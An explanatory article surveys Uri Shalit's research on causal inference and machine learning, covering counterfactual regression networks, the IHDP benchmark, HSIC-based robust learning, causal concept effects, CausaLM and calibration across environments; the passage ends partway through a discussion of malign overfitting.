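# Uri Shalit on causality and reliable machine learning

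## From prediction to cause and effect, 2016–2018

Uri Shalit is an associate professor of statistics at Tel Aviv University and a visiting research scientist at Google. He received his doctorate in neural computation from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2014, then was a postdoctoral researcher in David Sontag's Clinical Machine Learning Lab, first at New York University and later at MIT. He joined the Technion in Haifa in 2017 and moved to Tel Aviv in 2024. He works on machine learning for healthcare, on methods that combine machine learning with causal inference (the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions), and on using causal ideas within machine learning.

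In 2016 Shalit and Sontag taught the *Causal Inference Tutorial* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. It aimed to bring machine-learning practitioners closer to causal inference as statisticians, epidemiologists and economists practise it. Its sample questions included whether one medication lowers blood sugar more than another and whether longer maternity leave improves children's development. The tutorial was meant to teach the two main languages of the subject, potential outcomes and causal graphs (diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects), along with working tools and the newest research. Shalit and Sontag argued that machine learning could help answer such questions because the data had grown so large and complex, and that its researchers should want to help because the answers matter to society.

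In a talk abstract in his own name, Shalit (2017) made the sharper complaint that supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, does not account for causality or for the feedback that arises once people act on predictions. He also wrote that existing causal methods could not handle rich modern records and often estimated effects for whole populations, whereas a doctor has to treat an individual patient. *Learning to Act from Observational Data* (Shalit, 2018) opens in nearly the same words and names electronic health records as the example that motivated his research.

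### Two outcomes, one of them missing

A doctor can prescribe medication A or B to a 54-year-old woman with high blood sugar. Her two potential outcomes are her blood sugar levels in a few months under A and under B. The effect of choosing B over A is the difference between them. Her record will contain only the outcome under the medication she takes, and the other is a counterfactual. Data on real patients therefore never include an observed treatment effect for any patient, so a model cannot learn to estimate effects in the usual way, from examples with known answers.

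Researchers can hope to estimate only an average effect. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference the treatment makes among people with the same recorded features. Shalit's early papers mostly call this the "individual treatment effect," a slight overstatement, since two patients with identical records may still respond differently.

Confounding biases the obvious estimate of a treatment's effect, which comes from comparing people who got the treatment with people who did not. A confounder is a factor that influences both which treatment people get and their outcomes. If wealthier parents more often send their children to pre-kindergarten, and their children earn more later anyway, then the difference in earnings found by a raw comparison is partly due to wealth rather than pre-kindergarten.

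Researchers can estimate the effects of treatments from patient records if four assumptions hold. Ignorability means that the records include every confounder, so that among people with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is independent of their potential outcomes. Overlap means that people with the same features have some chance of receiving each treatment; if no young patient ever got drug B, the records contain nothing about young people on B. The third assumption is that patients don't interfere with one another, as they do when one person's vaccination protects a neighbour. Consistency means that the recorded outcome for a patient who took drug A is that patient's potential outcome under A, which fails if "drug A" covers several quite different doses. Ignorability is the troublesome assumption because data alone cannot test it. Whether it holds for a given clinical problem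 has to be judged by people who know how doctors in that setting choose treatments.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 patients have the same disease, and 100 are young and 100 are old. Of the young patients, 80 get drug A and 20 get drug B. Of the old patients, 20 get A and 80 get B. They recover as follows.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Old | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
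| All | 72 of 100 (72%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Overall, A is ahead by 14 points, but B is ahead by 10 among both the young and the old. The doctors give A mostly to young people, who tend to recover whatever they take, so A's total comes mostly from the young.

A model that predicts recovery from the drug alone forecasts that 72% of patients on A and 58% of patients on B will recover. Both forecasts are exactly right as long as the doctors keep prescribing the same way, so the model would pass any test on next year's patients from the same hospital. But if someone reads the forecasts as the drugs' effects and puts everyone on A, only 60% recover, far below the forecast 72% and below the 65% who recovered before the change. Putting everyone on B would have given 70%.

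If the records include age, an analyst can correct the comparison by calculating each drug's recovery rate within each age group, then averaging those rates over the ages of all the patients. This method, called covariate adjustment, gives 60% for A and 70% for B. Without age, adding more patients would not help, because the figures 72% and 58% could equally come from a hospital where A really is 14 points better, and no one could tell the two hospitals apart from the records.

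Even with age recorded, predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the drug's effect. A model that uses each patient's age and ignores the drug has a mean squared error of 0.199, and adding the drug lowers it only to 0.197. Someone choosing between the models on accuracy would barely notice the difference, but the first model gives no estimate of the drug's effect, which is what the doctor needs. Sontag (2019), in *Causal Inference and Predicting Counterfactuals*, a lecture that reuses many slides Shalit made for the tutorial, summarizes the goal as "Identification, not prediction". The lecture also shows that if the outcome depends on the square of a feature such as age and the analyst fits a straight line, the estimated effect is off by an amount proportional to the omitted term. This error can be arbitrarily large, and it comes from the wrong shape of the model rather than from too few patients.

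### Treated and untreated as two populations

Machine learning researchers had already studied distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. In *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference*, Johansson, Shalit and Sontag (2016) argued that estimating causal effects from records is a distribution shift problem, even when all the records come from one hospital and nothing there changes.

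The drug example shows why. To learn how people recover on A, the model has the people who took A, and 80% of them are young. To estimate what A would have done for the people who took B, it must forecast for a group in which 80% are old. The first group is the training population, with answers attached, and the second is the population the model meets in use, with the answers missing. Ignorability keeps this manageable. At any given age, the recovery rate on A is the same in both groups, so only the mix of ages shifts. Machine-learning researchers know that special case as covariate shift, and they had tools for it. (Shalit later took the analogy the other way, from causal inference back to ordinary classifiers that meet new conditions.)

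### The network and its bound

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag built a neural network and a theorem on this idea in *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016), which appeared at ICML in 2017. The first layers of the network turn a patient's features into a representation, a new list of numbers in the same format for every patient. From this representation, one output branch predicts the outcome with treatment and another predicts it without, and the difference between them is the estimated effect. During training, a treated patient's record adjusts only the shared layers and the treated branch. The 2016 predecessor had fed the treatment into a single network as one more input, where its influence can get lost among hundreds of other numbers.

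Training minimises the prediction error on the recorded outcomes, weighted to compensate for the unequal sizes of the treated and untreated groups, plus a standard penalty for model complexity. Shalit and colleagues added to this sum a penalty on the distance between the two groups in the representation. This distance is an integral probability metric, the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function in a chosen family produces. They used two families, which give the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy. A weight α sets the strength of the distance penalty. The method is called counterfactual regression (CFR) when α is above zero and TARNet, the same network with no balancing, when α is zero.

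The theorem explains why such a penalty might help. In simplified notation:

error(CATE) ≤ 2 × [ error(treated) + error(untreated) + B × distance − 2σ² ]

The left side is the squared gap between the estimated and true CATE, averaged over everyone. The first two terms on the right are ordinary prediction errors, one for treated patients' outcomes under treatment and one for untreated patients' outcomes without it. Researchers can estimate both from records held back from training. The distance is the same one used in the penalty. B is a constant that depends on the representation and on how smoothly the errors vary across it. The last term corrects for noise, because prediction error includes unpredictable randomness in the outcomes, while the CATE is a difference of averages and contains none.

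The proof starts from the fact that an effect estimate is the difference between two forecasts. Its error is therefore at most twice the sum of two other errors, one for the treatments patients received and one for the treatments they did not. Records give the first error. The second belongs to what the paper calls a "topsy-turvy" world, with the same patients but with doctors who always prescribe the opposite. Because there is no data from that world, the proof replaces the second error with the prediction errors in the actual world plus the distance between the groups. In a randomised trial the two groups have the same make-up, so the distance is zero and only two ordinary prediction problems remain.

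A network could make the groups in the drug example identical by mapping young and old patients to the same point, but this would delete the confounder and bring back the comparison of 72% against 58%. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the representation is one-to-one, meaning that different patients never map to the same point. Shrinking the whole representation until every distance looks small does not help either, because B grows as the representation shrinks. But the training objective does not enforce the one-to-one condition. The method also usually cannot compute B, which is absorbed into α, and α is hard to tune when no held-out patient has a known effect. The bound is therefore better read as a reason for the design than as a guarantee to quote to a clinician. It also assumes ignorability, and Shalit and colleagues left hidden confounding as an open question.

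Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, later found the bound too loose even where overlap holds and data are unlimited. In the drug example, unlimited records would give all four recovery rates exactly, so the estimated effect would have no error. But the people on A would still be mostly young and the people on B mostly old, so the distance term would not shrink and the bound would still allow for error.

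Their answer was to reweight the patients before measuring anything. If each young patient on A counts as a quarter of a person and each old patient on A counts as four, the A group becomes 20% young and 80% old, like the B group. The distance between the groups falls to zero without discarding any information about age. With such weights, the new bound is tight when there is overlap and unlimited data, unlike the old one. Where overlap is thin, a handful of unusual patients carry enormous weights, and the estimate varies greatly with each of them. An algorithm can instead learn weights that leave some distance between the groups but give steadier estimates.

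### How well it worked

Since nobody can observe true effects, Shalit and colleagues tested the method on data with simulated effects. The IHDP benchmark starts from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised experiment that offered home visits and child care to premature infants of low birth weight. The statistician Jennifer Hill removed a non-random part of the treated group, the children with non-white mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children with 25 recorded features each. She then simulated the outcomes, so the true effect for every child is known. The errors below are for children whose outcomes were withheld from the models, averaged over 1,000 simulations. The CATE column gives the root mean squared error.

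| Method | Error in CATE | Error in average effect |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, Wasserstein distance | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| CFR, maximum mean discrepancy | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| TARNet (no penalty) | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Balancing neural network (2016) | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Two separate linear regressions | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Causal forest | 3.8 | 0.40 |

The new networks are clearly more accurate on the CATE. The penalty, the part the theorem motivates, accounts for the smaller share of the gain. TARNet, which has no penalty, already cuts the error of the 2016 network by more than half, and adding the penalty reduces it by another fifth. The advantage nearly disappears for the average effect. On the children used to fit the models, two plain linear regressions had an average-effect error of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the best CFR variant.

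A second test used records from a job-training programme, part of which was a randomised trial. The penalty made no difference to the quality of decisions on new cases. Shalit and colleagues thought this was because they could score the decisions only on the randomised part, where the two groups are already balanced. Causal forests did slightly better than either network.

Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, traced much of TARNet's large advantage over causal forests on IHDP to the way the data were simulated. The outcome without treatment is an exponential function of a weighted sum of the child's features, and the outcome with treatment is a linear function of nearly the same sum. This suits a network with shared layers, because a single quantity drives both outcomes. Causal forests estimate the effect directly, and here the effect is a linear function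 minus an exponential one, which is harder to learn than either outcome.

Averaging makes matters worse because the spread of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 simulations, so a few extreme runs dominate any mean score. In the runs with little spread, forests did better than networks. Curth and van der Schaar then changed the simulation slightly to make the effect itself linear, which reversed the ranking and put the causal forest first throughout. They deliberately left the balancing penalty out of their comparison, so their results cast doubt on the network design's lead over forests but don't address the gap between CFR and TARNet.

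That gap has a different weakness. Hill's deletion left the benchmark that made the method well known with no treated children of non-white mothers. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that overlap, a condition of the method's theorem, therefore fails by construction.

Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) extended the critique, pointing out that simulated benchmarks need not resemble real data. Researchers have kept using IHDP. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) reports scores on it but notes that they depend on the few hardest simulations, and *B-SLIM* (2026) uses 100 versions of it that have the same children and treatments and differ only in the simulated outcomes. In a much broader test, *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* ran 16 modern CATE methods on 43,200 data sets, and 62% of the estimates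 had a larger squared error than assuming that the treatment has no effect.

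## Causal ideas for robust and explainable models, 2019–2020

The 2016 networks applied machine learning to causal questions. In a 2019 talk in Tübingen, *Causal Inference and Machine Learning: a Two-Way Street*, Shalit also asked what causal inference could offer machine learning. He named learning robust classifiers and interpreting image-recognition systems, two tasks in which nobody chooses a treatment. His January 2020 talk in Zurich, "Causality-inspired machine learning", was entirely about such uses of causal inference. The abstract, which Maurer (2020) circulated in *FDS Seminar by Uri Shalit, Technion, 22.01.2020, Zurich*, lists three projects. One evaluates a decision rule when the records omit part of the situation. Another helps image models recognise combinations of object and attribute that were missing from their training images. The third aims for predictions that stay stable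 under changes nobody knew of in advance. Shalit's project page at the Technion gives a practical example of this aim, training on data from one hospital and succeeding at other, unseen hospitals.

### Stable mechanisms

The hope of stability rests on the independence of cause and mechanism, the principle that the process that turns a cause into an effect does not depend on how common the cause is. In the example of drugs A and B, if another hospital gives A mostly to old patients, its overall recovery rate on A will be lower than 72%, but 80% of the young and 40% of the old will still recover. A model can therefore be used at the new hospital if it has learned the rates by age, but not if it has learned only the overall 72%.

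This works if the features cause the outcome and the distribution of the outcome given the features stays the same. The first condition is a reason to expect the second. When the outcome causes the features instead, the second can fail because the mix of patients changes. Suppose 90% of people with a disease test positive, and so do 10% of healthy people. If half of the patients have the disease, 90% of the positive results are correct, but if one patient in ten has it, only half are. The disease causes the test result, so the chance of a positive result given the disease stays the same. A model that predicts the disease from the test learns the chance of disease given a positive result, which changes with the mix of patients. Even when the features do cause the outcome, the second condition can fail, for instance if the new hospital has better nursing and everyone recovers more often.

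### Errors that carry no information about the inputs

Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, assumed that the mechanism stays the same in the new population and used no data from that population. Under this assumption, a flexible enough model with enough data would learn the mechanism exactly, and a new mix of cases would do no harm. An imperfect model can do badly on a new mix because ordinary training allows large errors on cases that are rare in the training data.

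Their toy example has an input that is 0 or 1 and an outcome that always equals it. The learner must choose between two models, one that always predicts 1 and one that predicts the input minus 0.01. With one training case in 20,000 at input 0, the first model has the smaller mean squared error, 0.00005 against 0.0001, so ordinary training picks it. If the two inputs then swap frequencies, the first model is wrong almost every time, while the second is still off by only 0.01 because its error, unlike the first model's, does not depend on the input.

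Greenfeld and Shalit built their method on this difference. They assumed that

Y = f\*(X) + ε, with ε independent of X

where X is the input, Y the outcome, f\* the mechanism and ε noise. A model h that matches the mechanism leaves only noise behind, so its error Y − h(X) carries no information about X. They therefore trained h to make its errors independent of its inputs, instead of making them small. Mooij and colleagues had proposed the same training goal in 2009 for learning causal graphs; Greenfeld and Shalit applied it to robustness and proved guarantees for it.

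Zero correlation is too weak a test of independence, since a model's errors can average zero at every age and still be far larger among the old. Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded continuous function of one has zero covariance with every such function of the other. Nobody can check all of those functions. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) restricts them to two spaces built from kernels, which are formulas that score how similar two data points are. It is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the cross-covariance operator between the spaces, in effect a sum of squared covariances over a full set of basis functions from each. With suitable kernels it is zero only when the variables are independent. The estimate from n cases is

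HSIC ≈ trace(K H R H) / (n − 1)²

K is a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, R is the same kind of table for the errors, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when cases with similar inputs also have similar errors. At each training step, the algorithm takes a small batch of cases, computes both tables and adjusts the model to lower HSIC. Adding a constant to every prediction leaves HSIC unchanged, so the algorithm sets that constant at the end by matching the average prediction to the average outcome. In the toy example, this last step removes all of the second model's error.

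The guarantee concerns the worst case over a family of new populations:

worst squared error ≤ 2 × M × HSIC + bias² + σ²

HSIC here comes from the training population alone. M grows with the complexity of the shifts in the family, the bias is the average gap between f\* and h in training, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which no model can remove. (The published bound uses HSIC itself, although for a squared norm the inequality behind it calls for the square root. The bound is then looser when a little dependence remains, and the same when none does.)

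The family includes only changes in the mix of inputs, and only fairly smooth ones, because the ratio of new to old frequencies has to be a function in the kernel space. It excludes inputs that never occur in training. The noise assumption is restrictive too. If outcomes vary more among sicker patients, even the true mechanism leaves errors that depend on the inputs. Yes-or-no outcomes generally violate the assumption. The forecast for a patient with a 90% chance of recovery is off by 0.1 or 0.9, while the forecast for a patient with a 50% chance is always off by 0.5. Greenfeld and Shalit offered a looser argument for classifiers. The error is also the gradient of the usual training loss, so if it is independent of the inputs, no group of inputs would pull the model in a different direction from the rest.

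Greenfeld and Shalit's rotated-digits experiment goes beyond what the theorem covers. They trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and tested them on digits rotated by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction. They used a convolutional network and plain networks with two and four hidden layers, and ran each experiment 20 times. Every network lost a lot of accuracy on the rotated digits. For every architecture, the HSIC-trained networks did better on these digits than those trained with the standard loss, though the paper plots the margins without tabulating them. The bound cannot explain this gain, because strongly rotated digits hardly occur among the training images. The causal direction is also wrong, since the writer's choice of digit causes the image.

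They did tabulate results from a test on microscope images of mouse cells, in which the model identifies one of seven fluorescent proteins. The figures are percent accuracies, averaged over the proteins.

| Test images | Standard loss | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training plates | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Same plates, different wells | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| Different plates and days | 91.7 | 93.4 |
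| Different day and microscope | 93.8 | 95.3 |

HSIC gains the most points where conditions changed most, but it removes a larger share of the errors on the held-out images, where conditions did not change (half, compared with a fifth to a quarter on the two hard sets). It seems to have produced a better classifier in general, so robustness can explain only part of the improvement. Averaging each prediction over five crops of the image, a common technique, reduces HSIC's lead on the hard sets to 0.8 points.

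The bicycle rental tests used a linear model to predict demand from the weather in a season left out of training. HSIC had the lowest or joint lowest error variance in six of the eight tests. Its largest improvement on ordinary least squares was from 41.7 to 40.8, and it did worse for the first season of both years. The method's practical attraction is that it needs only a single training set, while rival causal methods required a causal graph or data from several environments. Later experiments directly tested the separate question of whether features that cause the outcome generalise better.

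### Whether a model uses a concept

A classifier that relies on a passing correlation will fail when the correlation disappears, so it helps to know what a classifier relies on. Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including Shalit, argued in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) that many explanation methods get this wrong. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in a collection of photographs, and a classifier has learned to recognise bicycles by their shape. Its output for "bicycle" is higher on photographs with cars, because those photographs tend to contain bicycles. A method based on correlations will therefore identify the cars as an explanation, even though editing them out barely changes the output.

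The Causal Concept Effect measures the result of that editing:

CaCE = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

Here f is the classifier's output, E is an average over images and C is the concept, present or absent. The "do" means adding the concept to an image or removing it while leaving everything else unchanged, rather than selecting images that happen to have it. This is an average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. Researchers can run the classifier on as many images as they like, so to find the missing potential outcome they need only the same image with the concept added or removed.

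The simplest demonstration uses pictures of a single bar, which the classifier must label horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical ones are green. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, a perfect classifier that ignores colour would answer "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones, a difference of 0.8. When Goyal and colleagues recoloured each test bar, their trained network gave the same answers as before, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method that looks for a concept's direction in the network's internal activity, gave colour its maximum score of 1.0.

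For more realistic images, they pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these scenes because they are easy to confuse. When scenes were easy to tell apart, the object did not affect the classifiers' output. Since they could paste or omit the object, they knew its true effect on the classifier.

| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect | CaCE from generated images | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
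|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Researchers usually cannot edit a concept by hand, so the estimates in the third column come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from short codes. It produced pairs of images from the same code, one with the object and one without. These estimates are close to the true effects, while both correlational methods exaggerate the effect in every row. A variant that started from a real photograph and regenerated it with the concept flipped did much worse, giving 0.35 where the true effect was 0.69.

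The generator learns from the same lopsided data, though, and may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. No test can rule this out, but Goyal and colleagues proposed two checks that can reveal a bad generator. In images of coloured digits, changing the digit should have a large effect. They expected a score near the maximum of 0.2 and measured 0.152. Changing a random dummy label should have no effect, and it scored 0.003. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails when concepts exclude each other.

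### Making a language model forget

Text posed a harder problem, because in 2020 no system could reliably rewrite an article about one politician as the same article about another. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, with Shalit again among the authors, changed the model's representation of the text and left the text alone. They worked with BERT, an early language model that turns a text into numbers for a classifier to use. After BERT's initial training, they trained a copy further on this objective:

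loss = language tasks + control concept − λ × treated concept

Each term is a prediction error. The language tasks are BERT's own, such as guessing masked words, and they preserve the copy's language ability. The minus sign means that training pushes the copy to make the treated concept, such as the gender of the person in the text, impossible to predict. The weight λ sets the strength of that push. The control term makes the copy retain a related concept that might be a confounder, such as race. Feder and colleagues then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the copy, ran both on the same texts and added up the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If the probabilities go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect on that text is 0.6. The average over all test texts is the estimated effect of the concept.

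To create examples where a concept's effect was known, they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews. They also generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods from templates and swapped the names and pronouns to change gender or race. The concept has almost no correlation with the right answer in the "balanced" data, but they built in a strong correlation in the "aggressive" data.

| Concept and data | True effect | CausaLM | Difference without intervention | Removal without controls |
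|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were within 0.04 of the true effect in all nine tests, including three with a weaker built-in correlation. Correlation mostly understated the effects in these tests, whereas it had exaggerated them on images. Gender affected the mood classifier even in the balanced data, which suggests that BERT had learned gender associations in its original training. For race in the balanced data, however, the estimate was three times the true effect. One likely reason is that CausaLM compares two separately trained classifiers and counts every difference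 as positive, so chance differences add up instead of canceling.

Forgetting also made the classifiers more robust. Feder and colleagues trained them on the aggressive data and tested them on the balanced data, which lacked the built-in correlation. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 97.1% when the copy had forgotten gender, and from 58.4% to 74.2% when it had forgotten a topic associated with favourable reviews.

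The approach's weak point is that removing one concept may remove others. The method in the last column of the table deletes a concept without protecting any others, and it estimates the effect of race as 0.591, when the true effect is 0.014. CausaLM's control term protects the concepts that the researcher names, and a classifier's accuracy at recovering them from the copy fell by only 2 to 10 points. Feder and colleagues accepted that concepts they had not checked could have been degraded. Choosing the controls therefore requires a view of how the texts were produced, just as assuming ignorability requires knowledge of how doctors choose treatments.

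Some concepts may be inseparable. In a clinical note, a doctor's proposed treatment follows from the patient's depression, so it makes little sense to imagine the note without the depression but with the same treatment. Removing a concept is also different from changing its value. The true effects for gender compare a man with a woman, whereas CausaLM compares a text that reveals gender with a representation that hides it.

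### Causal claims about language models in 2026

Later researchers returned to the counterfactual texts that CausaLM was designed to avoid. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a second model that learns to mimic the model being explained, on both original texts and approximate counterfactual versions. Language models can now write such versions, and much of the debate is now about what kind of evidence supports a causal claim about a model.

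Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sorted such claims with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. On the first rung, a researcher shows only that some internal activity predicts refusal. On the second, the researcher changes the activity and refusals become more or less frequent. This establishes an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the activity is the model's only refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attacks. The third rung concerns whether a particular prompt that got past the model would have been refused had the activity been different. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often have evidence from one rung but make claims from a higher one, and that this is one reason their findings fail under distribution shift. TCAV's result on the coloured bars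 is a mistake of this kind. Goyal and colleagues avoided it with the recoloured bars because they had both versions of every image.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions needed to draw its causal claims from its evidence. A second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, also found no such sections.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which shares a co-author, Roi Reichart, with CausaLM, is more ambitious. Its goal is a causal graph of all the concepts between a text and a language model's answer. The model first classifies a set of texts, then proposes concepts that distinguish its answers and marks which answers each concept supports in each text. In a diagnosis task, for example, it might mark "headache" as evidence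 for both migraine and sinusitis. Next it rewrites the texts one concept at a time. It might remove the sensitivity to light from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". The method keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. An algorithm then infers the graph from the enlarged set of texts.

The limit on side effects addresses CausaLM's weak point, but it covers only the concepts on the list, and the model under study is also used to check whether they changed. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also assume that the text affects the answer only through those concepts. They tested three models on diagnosis, film reviews and judging tasks. The models' concepts were similar for structured synthetic texts but differed for natural texts. Each concept's causes in the graph predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. This is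 evidence of association, the first rung of the ladder of causation. Goyal and colleagues had a true effect to compare with for their pasted objects, but nobody has a true graph of a language model's reasoning.

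## Calibration across environments and the limits of invariance, 2021–2025

In December 2021 Shalit gave the opening invited talk at the NeurIPS workshop *Causal Inference & Machine Learning*, whose organisers included Judea Pearl and Yoshua Bengio. The talk was titled *Calibration, out-of-distribution generalization and a path towards causal representations*. A model is calibrated if its forecast probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of the patients it gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% have it. In a paper at the same conference, Shalit and three colleagues argued that a model calibrated in each of several places is more likely to work in a new one.

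Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients whose X-rays carry a mark left by the scanner. In the first hospital 90 of these patients have the disease, and in the second 70 do. A model trained on the pooled records gives each of them an 80% chance of disease. That forecast is calibrated on the pooled records, since 160 of the 200 patients are ill, but it is 10 points too low in the first hospital and 10 points too high in the second. If 75% of patients with a certain symptom have the disease in each hospital, a forecast based on that symptom is calibrated in both.

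The mark is a spurious feature, meaning that its link to the outcome changes from one environment (here, a hospital) to another. The mismatch between the two hospitals makes this clear before anyone uses the model at a third, where the mark might mean 40%. Agreement between two hospitals is weaker evidence that a feature is stable, because a third may still differ.

### What calibration guarantees

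Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call a model f calibrated across environments if

E[ Y | f(X) = p, environment e ] = p

for every forecast p and every training environment e. Here X is the patient's features and Y is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Invariance asks for slightly less, only that the left side be the same in every environment. A model that forecasts 60% for everyone with the symptom above is invariant but not calibrated, and relabelling its 60% as 75% fixes it. Wald and colleagues proved that such a relabelling always exists for an invariant model and never increases its squared error. Calibration can therefore stand in for invariance, and researchers already know how to measure it. It is not enough by itself, though. If half the patients are ill in every hospital, forecasting 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated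 and useless.

Their main theorem concerns linear classifiers whose features have a normal distribution among the ill and among the healthy. Some features relate to the disease in the same way everywhere, while the means and spreads of the spurious ones change. If a classifier with weights w is calibrated in every training environment, then

(w·μₑ) / (wᵀ Σₑ w) = t

with the same t in every environment e. The vector μₑ holds the features' averages among the ill (the averages among the healthy are its negative), and Σₑ describes how the features vary within each group. Every environment adds an equation, but the number of weights stays the same. With more than 2d environments, where d is the number of spurious features, the equations force the weight of every spurious feature to zero, barring exact coincidences among the environments. The model is then calibrated in every new environment of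 this kind too.

Under the theorem, a model can use a consequence of the disease, such as the way a tumour looks on an X-ray, as well as its causes, if that consequence looks the same everywhere. But the theorem also assumes that the disease is equally common everywhere, so it does not cover the earlier example of a diagnostic test whose positive results mean less where the disease is rare. A companion theorem for regression allows the mix of causes to vary. With enough environments, a calibrated model gives the causes their true weights and the spurious features no weight.

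The number of environments is a serious restriction. The tumour scans in Camelyon17, a dataset used in the experiments, come from five hospitals. Training on all five would cover only two spurious features, and an image can easily contain more. The theorems also assume linear models and unlimited data. Wald and colleagues regard the theorems as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

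### Calibrating in practice

The simplest method is to train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and keep the one with the lowest average calibration error across the training environments. Wald and colleagues tested this error measure on images of digits coloured red or green, where the link between digit and colour flips in the test data. Across 300 models, its correlation with test accuracy was −0.92. The correlation was −0.59 for the penalty used in invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a 2019 method for learning a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

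To adjust a model that is already trained, Shalit and his co-authors used isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with a non-decreasing function of it. The standard version fits that function to data pooled from all the training environments. Their robust version minimises the squared error in the training environment where that error is largest.

The most thorough method, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), adds a penalty during training:

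penalty = Σₑ (1/mₑ²) Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ − fᵢ)(cⱼ − fⱼ) k(fᵢ, fⱼ)

For case i, fᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel k is large when two confidences are close, and mₑ is the number of cases in environment e. If a model is 90% confident about a group of cases but right about only 70% of them, the products in that group are positive on average and the penalty rises. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only when the model is calibrated in every training environment.

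Wald and colleagues tested the methods on WILDS, a set of benchmarks with real distribution shifts. The results are percent accuracies for models that started from ordinary training.

| Test | Original | Pooled calibration | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst new region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tumour scans, new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
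| Toxic comments, average over groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Invariance cannot explain all of these large gains, because pooled calibration, which ignores the environments, accounts for about half of the total gain on the tumour scans and most of it on the comments. In a yes-or-no task, isotonic regression never reverses the order in which a model ranks two cases, so it cannot make the model stop using a spurious feature. It can only move the point at which a forecast crosses 50%. The satellite images are better evidence for the theory, because pooled calibration barely helped there and CLOvE added 11 points. The tumour results also varied a lot across four runs, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 14.4 points for the original model and 4.9 with CLOvE.

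### When a perfect fit prevents invariance

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly. A model that is certain and correct about every training case is calibrated in every training environment, whatever features it uses, so calibration on those data becomes meaningless. Researchers had noticed that other invariance penalties also stopped working on such models. Wald, Yona, Shalit and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that changing the penalty may not help. The title plays on "benign overfitting", the finding that networks with a perfect fit often do well on new data from the same source.

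Their proof uses a simple world in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the features are

x = y (μ_c + θ μ_s) + noise

The core signal μ_c is the same in every environment. The spurious signal μ_s is at right angles to it and has a strength θ that varies by environment between −1 and 1. The learner gets data from two environments and must find a linear classifier that does well at every θ. The accuracy of a classifier with weights w depends on w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s). If w relies on the spurious signal at least as much as on the core signal, this sum is zero or negative at θ = −1, and the classifier does no better than chance there.

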